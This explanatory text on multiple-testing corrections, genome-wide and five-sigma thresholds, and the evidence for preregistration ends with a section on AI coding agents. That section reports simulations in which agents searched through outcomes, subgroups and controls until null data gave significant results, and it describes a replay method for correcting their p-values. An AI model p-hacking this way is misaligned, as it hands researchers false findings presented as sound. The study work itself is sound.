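The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg methods need all the p-values at once. But technology companies run tens of thousands of randomised comparisons of web pages each year and want to act on each result as it arrives. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for this situation, where nobody knows how many tests are still to come.

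The simplest approach is to choose a series of cutoffs that adds up to alpha, such as 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. This controls the family-wise error rate by the union bound, but later tests have almost no chance of success. In 2008, Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed a budget that shrinks with each test and grows with each finding. This works for the false discovery rate because a new finding increases the denominator, leaving room for more false positives in the numerator.

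A researcher using LORD++, one method of this type, could start with a budget of 0.025 and use half of it on the first test, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. The first finding adds 0.025 to the budget and each later one adds 0.05, and the researcher divides each addition among the following tests in the same way. If the ten p-values in the example arrive from smallest to largest, the first six cutoffs are 0.0125, 0.019, 0.034, 0.042, 0.046 and 0.048, and there are six findings. If they arrive in the opposite order, the budget is nearly gone before the first small p-value appears, and there are no findings. Recommended schedules decline more slowly than this one, so the order usually matters less. Researchers can also test the most promising hypotheses first, as long as they choose them without looking at the p-values.

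Robertson and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with 1,000 tests. Dividing a fixed error budget among the tests found fewer than 20% of the real effects in every setting. LORD++ did considerably better unless real effects were very rare, but it always found fewer than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses all the results at once. Two newer methods, SAFFRON and ADDIS, preserve their error budget by deducting nothing for some tests, and they found more real effects than Benjamini–Hochberg when such effects were common.

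The usual proofs for these methods assume independent p-values. That assumption is reasonable for separate web experiments but not when many researchers query one public database. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) covers the intermediate case, where p-values are positively related to others nearby in the sequence.

Checking a single test repeatedly as data come in creates a similar problem, which e-values can solve. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the gambler's chance of ever having $20 is at most 5%, so a researcher can check after every observation and stop when the e-value reaches 20. Grosso and colleagues' account of e-values implies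 that the gambler can search ten places at once by betting ten cents on each. A success in one place then has to multiply its stake by 200 to reach $20, which is ten times the usual requirement and the same penalty as Bonferroni's.

### The genome-wide threshold

In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare people's DNA at hundreds of thousands or millions of positions to find variants that are more common in people with some disease or trait. At a cutoff of 0.05, a million tests of irrelevant variants would produce 50,000 false positives. The field's standard cutoff is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is a Bonferroni correction, 0.05 divided by one million. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits this cutoff to Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas.

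The million is an estimate of how many independent tests it takes to cover the human genome. Tests of nearby variants aren't independent, because variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives one way to calculate the number. In people of European descent, testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests, and the genome has about 6,000 such stretches, for a total of about 900,000 tests. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, shuffled real British data instead and got a similar cutoff, 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

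The threshold is set for the whole genome rather than for each study, so a laboratory cannot loosen it by testing fewer variants. Every study in the field corrects for the same family of tests, which is fixed in advance.

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium reached a similar figure in 2007 without counting tests. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, the consortium assumed one real association for every 100,000 variants without one and a 50% chance of detecting it, and it wanted ten true findings for every false one. The odds that a finding is true are 1/100,000 × 0.5/alpha, and setting them to 10 gives an alpha of 5 × 10⁻⁷. By this argument, the cutoff must be strict because real associations are rare, so someone testing a single variant picked at random would need the same cutoff.

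Earlier genetic studies had used ordinary cutoffs, and few of their findings replicated. The consortium reported 21 associations, and other researchers have since replicated virtually all of them. In a larger check, *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals* retested 6,289 variants that had passed the genome-wide threshold in earlier studies. In the UK Biobank, a database of about half a million volunteers, 85% passed it again. The rate was 94.8% for measured traits but only 58.1% for yes-or-no traits. Some of the failures are probably real effects too weak to pass such a strict cutoff twice, since the rates improved when the researchers loosened it for the second test. The field needed large samples to achieve this reliability, and studies of height, obesity and schizophrenia have used more than 100,000 people.

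Geneticists who test rarer variants need stricter cutoffs, but they can set different cutoffs for different groups of variants. *Genetic architecture of band neutrophil fraction in Iceland* tested about 34 million variants, with a cutoff of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the 9,147 most likely to disrupt a gene and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the 27 million least likely to matter. Across all the groups, the cutoffs multiplied by the numbers of variants add up to 0.05, as the union bound requires.

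### Five sigma and the 750 GeV bump

Particle physicists often look for a new particle as a bump in a graph, an unusual number of collisions at one mass. If theory does not predict the mass, they have to scan a wide range, and a random bump could appear anywhere in it. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. The local p-value is the chance of a random bump at least as strong as the one observed at that mass, and the global p-value is the chance of one anywhere in the range. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, and it plays the role of m.

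Physicists express p-values in sigmas, the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. A discovery conventionally requires five sigma, a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. Grosso and colleagues trace the rule to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that physicists examined enough graphs each year to produce 100,000 potential bumps. Chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. At the time, physicists judged many bumps by eye. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to use it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the real one.

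In December 2015, the teams behind ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, presented an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass of around 750 GeV, six times that of the Higgs boson. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reports a local significance of 3.9 sigma, or about 1 chance in 21,000. To find the global significance, the ATLAS team simulated many data sets without a new particle, searched each one across masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and a range of widths, and counted how often the strongest excess was at least as significant as the real one. This gave 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 56, which implies a trial factor (the ratio of the two probabilities) of roughly 370. The CMS excess fell from 3.4 sigma locally to 1.6 globally, according to *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016).

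These global figures are unremarkable, but each covers only one experiment, and two experiments with bumps at nearly the same mass made a stronger case than either figure alone. New data settled the matter. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2016) reports about four times as many collisions as in 2015 and no excess near 750 GeV. ATLAS's new data showed no noticeable excess there either. The physicists already knew which mass to check in the new data, so they did not need a trial factor. The largest bump in the new CMS data was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma and a global significance below one sigma.

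Breadth is only one reason for the five-sigma rule. Others, listed by Lyons (2013) in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, include past claims that went away, errors in the equipment or the background estimate, and the low prior probability of many new particles. These vary so much that Lyons objects to a single rule. He suggests three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts, seven for gravitational waves, which could appear at any time and in many forms, and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. Physicists usually apply the rule to the local significance, so a search with a large trial factor faces a lower standard than one with a small factor. Grosso and colleagues recommend applying it to the global significance instead.

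### Whether to correct at all

In 1990, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that researchers should not adjust for multiple comparisons. A correction prevents errors only where there is no effect, and it makes researchers miss more of the effects that exist. Rothman thought that routine correction treats chance as the first explanation for any finding, which is a poor starting point for studying a world that follows regular laws. He also thought that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

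*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) raises a related objection, calling it a fallacy to use family-based error rates to draw conclusions about individual hypotheses. If a doctor wants to know whether a drug affects sleep, it seems strange for the answer to depend on whether the researchers also measured weight. This resembles Rubin's argument about forking paths and has the same weakness. It works if the doctor chose sleep beforehand, but not if the researchers mention sleep because it was the outcome that reached significance.

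The harm Rothman's policy would do depends largely on what share of the tested effects are real. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected testing produced a false discovery rate of up to 65% when 1% of the effects were real, but below 5% when more than about 30% were. An epidemiologist who tests a few plausible causes of a disease and publishes every result may therefore do well to follow Rothman's advice. The same advice would have been disastrous in genetics, where almost none of the variants tested have a detectable relation to the disease.

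Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, also reject the standard corrections, but they propose a replacement. They doubt that effects in social science are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size wrong. Their solution is a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each one towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. If a group's own result is y with standard error s, and the true effects vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, the new estimate is

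(μ/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

This is a weighted average in which noisy results count for less. One of their examples is a set of experiments in eight schools on coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The best result was a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. With an overall average of about 8 points and a τ of 5, the formula reduces this gain to about 10, and their full analysis gives 11. A Bonferroni correction would have left the estimate at 28 and widened the margin of error. Shrinkage therefore reduces how much the best result is overstated, as well as reducing false positives.

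The model also makes differences between groups less significant. If all groups are equally noisy, it multiplies the z-score of a difference (its size in standard errors) by 1/√(1 + s²/τ²), where s is the noise in each group's estimate and τ is the true variation between groups. A z-score of 3 becomes 1.3 when the noise is twice the true variation, and 2.7 when it is half. The formula does not include the number of comparisons. The reduction depends on how much the groups really differ relative to the noise, and the model estimates the true variation from the data.

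Gelman and colleagues simulated the eight schools 1,000 times with small true differences and compared every pair. The ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of its significant differences had the right direction. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction. But it found only 0.5% of all comparisons significant, against 7% for the ordinary analysis, so shrinkage too misses real effects. The true effects in the simulation followed the bell curve that the model assumes, which gave the model an advantage.

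Shrinkage suits sets of similar effects, such as the effects of one programme in several schools. It is harder to justify when most effects are effectively zero and a few are large, and Gelman and colleagues accept that methods based on the false discovery rate may make sense in genetics. The researcher must also put every group into the model, because a model of only the best results would shrink them towards an average that is already too high. Gelman and colleagues also consider an ordinary correction reasonable for a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. They count 20 comparisons the data would have allowed, which lowers the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.0025, below the claim's p-value of 0.015.

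### Choosing the family

A researcher who corrects for multiple comparisons has to choose which tests to group together, and the choice can determine which findings are significant. If the ten tests in the example came from two separate papers with five each, the Bonferroni cutoff would be 0.01 and there would be three significant findings instead of two. If the researchers added ten more outcomes, the cutoff would be 0.0025 and only one of the original two findings would remain significant.

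Researchers can also manipulate the false discovery rate in the opposite direction. Suppose they add fifteen effects already known to be real, with p-values near zero. The p-value of 0.041 is now at rank 21 of 25, where the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is 0.042, so it becomes a finding. The guarantee still holds for the list as a whole, but because the known effects lower the overall error rate, the rate among the new findings can exceed the guaranteed limit.

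Physicists have the same difficulty deciding what counts as "elsewhere". It could be the mass range of one graph, all the searches by one team or everything a laboratory does. Grosso and colleagues point out that a three-sigma bump may impress the student who ran one search but mean little to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds. They recommend that researchers always state which definition they used. Lyons adds that it makes no sense to penalise an experiment for the wide searches of other experiments when it measures only a single quantity.

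Corrections are needed because somebody selects results, so a reasonable rule is that the family of tests should include every test that could have supplied the reported finding. If a paper highlights its best outcome, the family includes all the outcomes measured. When a journalist picks the most striking paper of the year, the family spans all of that year's papers, and no correction within a single paper can account for the journalist's choice. If researchers report everything and select nothing, readers can choose a family that suits their own question.

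### What every correction needs

These calculations assume that the researcher fixed the family of tests before seeing the data. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) disputes a claim about a possible particle with a mass of around 151 GeV. The physicists who made the claim had multiplied their local p-value by a trial factor of 5, but their critics calculated a factor of about 12 for the same scan. The critics added that neither figure covers choices of data and tests that the results might have influenced, because nobody outside the original team knew what it had planned.

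A correction also requires the right number of tests, including those the researcher abandoned. If the ten p-values above were the smallest of twenty, a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.005 would allow a family-wise error rate of up to 10%. The online methods don't need the total number of tests, but they still need a record of each one as it happens.

Finally, the p-values have to be valid. For ATLAS's bump, they depended on a curve for the number of photon pairs expected without a new particle. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* that this curve fitted poorly at high masses, and that a more flexible one reduced the local significance from 3.9 sigma to 2. ATLAS had tested whether its data needed a more complex version of its own curve and found that they did not. Correcting for the number of masses could not resolve this disagreement, because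 multiplying by a trial factor does not fix a p-value calculated from the wrong curve.

Such errors matter more as cutoffs become stricter. Lyons considers a five-sigma result whose uncertainty comes mainly from the equipment and the background estimate. If the true uncertainty is twice the physicists' estimate, the result is only 2.5 sigma. The true p-value is then about 20,000 times the reported one, a factor more than fifty times as large as ATLAS's whole correction for looking elsewhere.

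## Do preregistration and related rules work?

A correction for multiple tests is only as accurate as the count of tests it uses, and readers usually can't check that count. They also can't tell whether the researcher chose the analysis before or after seeing the data. Preregistration addresses both problems by letting readers compare the paper with a public, time-stamped plan that the researcher filed beforehand.

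### What the rules change

In the earlier example of a useless drug, a researcher who tested whichever sex showed the larger difference had a 9.75% chance of a false positive. If the researcher files a plan beforehand to test only the women, the choice no longer depends on the data, and the chance falls to 5%. A plan can also include a rule that depends on the data, such as testing the sex with the larger difference. The chance is then still 9.75%, but readers can see the rule, work out the error rate and correct for it.

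This protection covers only the decisions that the plan settles. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a standard from Jelte Wicherts and colleagues that an ideal plan describes every step, allows only one reading of each, and rules out any other steps. Real plans fall well short of this. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of medical trials, at first required few details of a trial's design and nothing about its main outcome or analysis. Observers of one preregistered Dutch trial found that the researchers made some decisions without noticing they had an alternative, so they could not have put those decisions in a plan.

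A registered report is a form of preregistration in which researchers submit their hypotheses and methods to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers criticise the plan, so vague parts can be corrected before the study starts. The journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers carry out the study properly, so a null result is no longer a reason for rejection. The disadvantage is that the researchers have to wait for the review before they can start.

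Multiverse analysis, which Gelman and three colleagues introduced under that name in 2016, takes the opposite approach by having the researcher run every defensible analysis and show all the results. For the study of fertility and red clothing, this would mean reporting all 36 analyses counted earlier. A specification curve plots and tests such a set. The researcher sorts the 36 estimates from smallest to largest and marks beneath each one the choices that produced it. If all the large estimates came from counting days 6 to 14 as fertile, readers would see that the finding depends on that window.

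The researcher can test the 36 analyses together with a permutation test, which shuffles the cycle days among the women. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many significant results as the real data.

These methods still depend on somebody's judgement about which analyses are defensible. A researcher can hide a real effect among poor analyses, or leave out analyses that fail to show an effect. As with the red-card teams, one chance pattern in the data can also affect most of the results. The number of possible analyses can be very large. One multiverse analysis that Maziarz cites included more than 16,000 pooled analyses of 12 trials of a diabetes drug.

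### Heart drugs and cancer drugs

Some evidence for registration comes from heart disease research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the one the trial mainly set out to measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

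None of the earlier trials had registered before publishing, and all of the later ones had. The comparison therefore can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. They looked for other explanations. Researchers had not switched to tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. A shortage of promising new drugs also seemed unlikely, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that had already been studied. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more directly involved in running the trials.

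The later trials also often measured different outcomes. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an intermediate primary outcome, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, but only 4 of the 25 later ones did. But this change can't explain the whole decline, because among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

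The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their declared primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. These figures show that researchers had an opportunity to choose a favourable outcome, but not how many of the earlier researchers did so.

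However, a study of cancer drugs did not find fewer positive results in registered trials. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, collected 137 published reports on 25 cancer drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2005. The new drug did significantly better in 36 of the 54 reports from registered trials (67%) and in 44 of the 83 from unregistered trials (53%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had expected registered trials to have the lower percentage.

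Here too the groups differed in other ways. The registered trials had a median of 696 patients, against 283 in the unregistered trials, and larger trials are more likely to detect a real effect. After adjusting for size, sponsorship and several design features, Rasmussen and colleagues estimated that registration multiplied the odds of a favourable result by 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 3.08. The data are therefore compatible with anything from registration cutting the odds by almost half to tripling them. The sample also included only published reports about approved drugs. If registration brought more failed trials into print, or exposed drugs that did not work, this sample would miss much of the effect.

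Other medical comparisons also disagree. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite one that found no difference between the results of registered and unregistered trials, and two that found larger effects in unregistered trials. All of these studies are observational. Nobody has randomly assigned researchers to preregister or not, so the two groups may differ in their care, funding or confidence in the treatment.

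### Psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. Wiseman and Watt describe this comparison alongside three others, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), Toth and colleagues (2021) and van den Akker and colleagues (2024).

| Comparison | Preregistered group | Results counted | Positive, preregistered | Positive, not preregistered |
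|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | First hypothesis in each paper | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Registered reports and other preregistered studies | First hypothesis in each paper | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Registered reports and other preregistered studies | All formal analyses | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Other preregistered studies only | All formal analyses | About 68% | About 68% |

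The 96% success rate in ordinary papers is suspicious even without a comparison group. If every hypothesis were true, the studies would still need an average power of 96% to produce it, and a common target is 80%. Some null results must therefore be missing, or some positive ones must come from flexible analysis. The 44% rate is easier to believe. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, it would result if about half the hypotheses were true (0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.44).

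The format may not explain the whole gap of 52 percentage points. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as replications of disputed findings, because they know the journal will publish a null result. Comparing registered reports with a random sample of other papers doesn't correct for this. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a closer match, comparing registered reports in sport and exercise science with ordinary papers from the same journals and years. In the registered reports, 54% of hypotheses were supported, compared with 79% in the ordinary papers. But there were only ten registered reports, and hypotheses in the same paper are not independent. For the first hypothesis in each paper, the rates were 70% and 86%, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.095).

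Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports, paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics, and found no difference. They concluded that they had no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking. The preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, so they should have detected more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives. But adjusting for sample size did not change the result. It may matter more that they counted every result, which gives little weight to a paper's main claim, where researchers have most reason to adjust the analysis.

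Their sample also contained only published studies. Ordinary preregistration doesn't commit a journal to publishing the results, so researchers and editors could have left null results unpublished in both groups. The largest gap in the table is for registered reports alone, which suggests that a journal's commitment to publish accounts for much of the difference. But four comparisons that used different methods can't establish this.

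### Parapsychology

Studies of psychic powers are useful here because such powers probably don't exist. As with the dead salmon, a success rate well above 5% therefore suggests an error. Wiseman and Watt used a registry at the University of Edinburgh. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to almost every one. Researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing has started.

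Among the preregistered studies, 16 of 100 hypotheses had significant results. In other papers from the same journals and period, 95 of 204 did (46.6%). Since hypotheses in the same experiment are related, Wiseman and Watt also counted experiments. At least one hypothesis had a significant result in 14 of the 42 preregistered experiments, compared with 59 of the 93 others.

Part of this gap probably comes from which results get published rather than how they were analyzed. The preregistered group included results posted only on the registry, while the comparison group contained only published papers. The groups may also have differed in quality, and the two authors, one of whom runs the registry, did the coding themselves. But an older experiment also found fewer significant results under similar rules. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of registered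 reports, in which 8.4% of the results were significant, compared with 28.4% in its other papers.

Even the 16% is about three times the rate that chance should produce. Fifteen of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had not posted results, but if all of them had failed, the rate would be about 11%, still above chance, assuming they tested as many hypotheses each as the rest. Wiseman and Watt mention poor randomisation and sensory leakage, in which participants pick up the answer through their ordinary senses. Preregistration doesn't rule out either flaw, because a researcher can preregister a flawed experiment and follow the plan exactly.

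### Plans that leave room

Economists often register a trial without writing an analysis plan, so the two practices can be compared. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these trials, 83 were preregistered, but only 44 of those had an analysis plan.

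Brodeur and colleagues looked at results close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance, an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, or journals reject results that narrowly miss it, too many results will lie just above the cutoff and too few just below. Among results between 1.46 and 2.46 standard errors from zero, the share above the cutoff was only 2 percentage points lower for preregistered studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

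An analysis plan seemed to matter more. Among preregistered trials, the share just above the cutoff was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a plan than for those without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely journals were to publish a significant result than a null one. The ratio was 1.38 for preregistered trials with a plan, 2.09 for preregistered trials without one, and 1.67 for trials that were not preregistered.

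The case for plans is weaker than these figures suggest. Among results near the cutoff, those from trials with a plan were less likely to be significant than those from preregistered trials without one, but no less likely than those from trials with no preregistration. If plans prevented p-hacking, trials with a plan should have done better than both other groups. Perhaps researchers who preregister without a plan differ from the rest in some other way. The comparison was also exploratory, because Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered it.

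Their data do show why registration alone might achieve little. They counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they started. Some entries were vague, listing an outcome such as "health outcomes" instead of something precise like the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the results in the preregistered papers were for outcomes that the registration did not describe.

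Researchers also depart from the plans they preregister. Clayson, Carbine and colleagues studied this in *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*. EEG records the brain's electrical activity, and processing the signal involves many choices. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 (16%) fully followed their plan. On average, about 60% of the details in the papers matched the registration.

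Clayson does not take this as a sign of fraud, and thinks busy researchers probably give little priority to reporting small changes. Full agreement on eight criteria, from the research question to the rules for excluding data, is also a strict standard. A change forced by a broken machine does little harm to the error rate, while one made because the planned test failed does more. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who defends preregistration and co-wrote the study of registered reports in psychology, argues that some changes make a study's conclusions more valid, for example when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. But readers can judge a change only if the paper reports it.

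Evidence from medicine suggests that many changes to registered outcomes are not innocent. Wiseman and Watt cite a review in which the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in about a third of preregistered trials. Rasmussen and colleagues describe an earlier study of trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, in which the vast majority of such discrepancies favoured significant results. If researchers changed outcomes only for practical reasons, we would not expect the changes to favour significant results so often.

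### Objections in principle

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a finding's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, rather than on the correct use of statistical tests. On this view, a precise theory already determines which comparison to make, and preregistering a test of a weak theory doesn't strengthen the theory.

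Both points are reasonable, but few theories in psychology are that precise. The theory behind the study of red clothing, for example, left at least 36 analyses open. Until a theory can settle such choices, researchers have to make them, and a plan ensures that they choose before the data can influence them. Defenders can also reply that preregistration was never supposed to improve theories. Lakens says its purpose is to let other researchers judge how capable a test was of proving the prediction wrong.

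Maziarz objects that even a perfect plan allows "pre-hacking". Journals favour novel results, and results often depend on small choices in design and analysis, so researchers who know their field can guess which choices will produce something publishable and preregister those. For example, a sponsor might enrol only the patients most likely to benefit from a drug. Someone testing an old antihistamine might compare it with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that also causes a dry mouth. Even if every team followed its plan exactly, the field would still accumulate careful studies that contradict one another.

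Preregistration does not prevent pre-hacking, but pre-hacking is a different problem from p-hacking. A trial of the most promising patients may give a true answer about those patients, and the mistake is to apply it to everyone else. In the antihistamine trial, patients with a dry mouth could guess that they had received the real drug, and their expectations could then improve their reported symptoms. This bias would make the result misleading even if the researcher had run only one test and never considered another.

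If a treatment has no effect and the experiment is unbiased, choosing a design in advance doesn't raise the false positive rate above 5%. Maziarz notes that twenty teams testing such a treatment can expect one false positive between them. A registry lets readers look for the other nineteen results when they might otherwise see only the false positive. Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes individual results more credible, and suggests adding multiverse analysis or focusing on treatments whose effects are large enough to appear under any reasonable design.

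Defenders of preregistration disagree about how complete a plan must be. Tom Hardwicke and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers think that a plan which settles some decisions brings some of the benefit, while Lakens and colleagues want it to settle all of them. Lakens also considers it too early to test whether preregistration reduces bias, because many plans are vague and researchers often depart from them. This is a fair criticism of the existing studies, but it also implies that preregistration will do less in practice than in principle, since it works only when researchers write detailed plans and follow them. Rubin goes further and argues that preregistration helps readers judge the severity of a test only if researchers may not deviate from the plan at all.

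### Which problem each rule reaches

Researchers can mislead readers by running tests they never mention, by choosing an analysis based on the data, or by leaving null results unpublished. The rules deal with these problems to different degrees.

| Rule | Hidden tests | Flexible analysis | Unpublished null results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry without an analysis plan | Reveals that a study exists, but not how many tests it involved | Limits the choice of primary outcome, if the entry names one precisely | Lets readers find missing studies, but does not make anyone publish them |
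| Detailed analysis plan | Lets readers spot planned tests that the paper leaves out | Fixes the decisions it covers, if researchers follow it | No commitment to publish |
| Registered report | Reviewers can compare the paper with the plan | Reviewers can also tighten the plan before the study starts | The journal has already agreed to publish |
| Multiverse or specification curve | Shows the analyses in the chosen set, but no others | Shows how far the result depends on the choices | No effect |

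The evidence is strongest for registered reports, although it comes from comparisons in which researchers chose the format themselves. The evidence for registration alone is mixed, and the heart trials, which are the best case for it, also had a declared primary outcome and close oversight from the funder. A multiverse analysis is most useful when the data already exist, because a researcher who has seen the data can no longer credibly commit to an analysis in advance.

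All of these rules depend on someone checking that they are followed. The EEG study registrations included 293 with no published paper. Some of those studies may still be in progress and others may have found nothing, but a registry at least lets readers count them and ask what happened to them.

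## What happens when AI agents choose the analysis?

A coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that can read files, write code and run it. Given a data set and a question, it can return a finished analysis and a written report. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

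Agents face the same choices as human researchers but make them much faster. In an experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes for $1.68. The work of running each analysis used to limit how many a researcher could try, and agents remove most of that limit.

AI agents also make forking paths easier to study. Software can log every model an agent fits, including the ones it abandons. A researcher can also restart the agent with the same instructions and no memory of the first run, give it different data, and see how it analyses them. Gelman and Loken could only infer how psychologists would have analysed different data.

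Reading an agent's log still takes work. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes "silent decisions", which appear in an agent's code but not in its write-up. It also reports that when Martin Bertran and colleagues sorted agents' choices into a fixed list of categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit.

### Significant results from a useless programme

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, from employment to psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. The researchers asked four agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. The agents had to use a standard regression, but they could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants and the control variables.

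Over about 100 such data sets, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result 98% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. A researcher who tested all 18 measures and reported the best would get a significant result 60% of the time if the measures were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna probably searched through subgroups and control variables as well.

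The individual tests were sound, so the false positives came from selection. In a related simulation, the researchers ran programs that agents had written on fresh data with no effects, and between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance. False positives also occurred with data from real experiments. The researchers took data from three published economics experiments and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added an imaginary treatment. GPT-6-Luna found a significant effect in 97% of 102 such data sets.

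Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to be selective, so these rates don't generalize to everything agents do. But the pressure was mild, and the agents were also instructed to explain their choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value by measuring how much more often an agent chooses an analysis when that analysis looks significant. The procedure has four steps:

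1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis, with a p-value u. The researcher keeps its code.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, each perhaps a tenth of the participants, and runs the saved code on every one. A subsample is favourable if the p-value is at or below u, and unfavourable otherwise.
3. The researcher restarts the agent, with its original instructions, on subsamples of both kinds. Each new run finishes its own analysis before it sees a description of the original one. It then states whether the two use the same model to test the same null hypothesis.
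4. The researcher works out how often the new runs chose the original analysis. Call this share a₁ on favourable subsamples and a₀ on unfavourable ones.

If the null hypothesis is true, a favourable result occurs with probability u. The agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis is therefore u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀. Dividing a₁ by this chance gives the selection multiplier, λ:

λ = a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

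corrected p-value = u × λ

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both cases, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. For the researcher in the earlier drug trial who tests whichever sex shows the larger difference, λ is 2 − u, so a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975. This matches the false positive rate of 9.75% calculated for that researcher.

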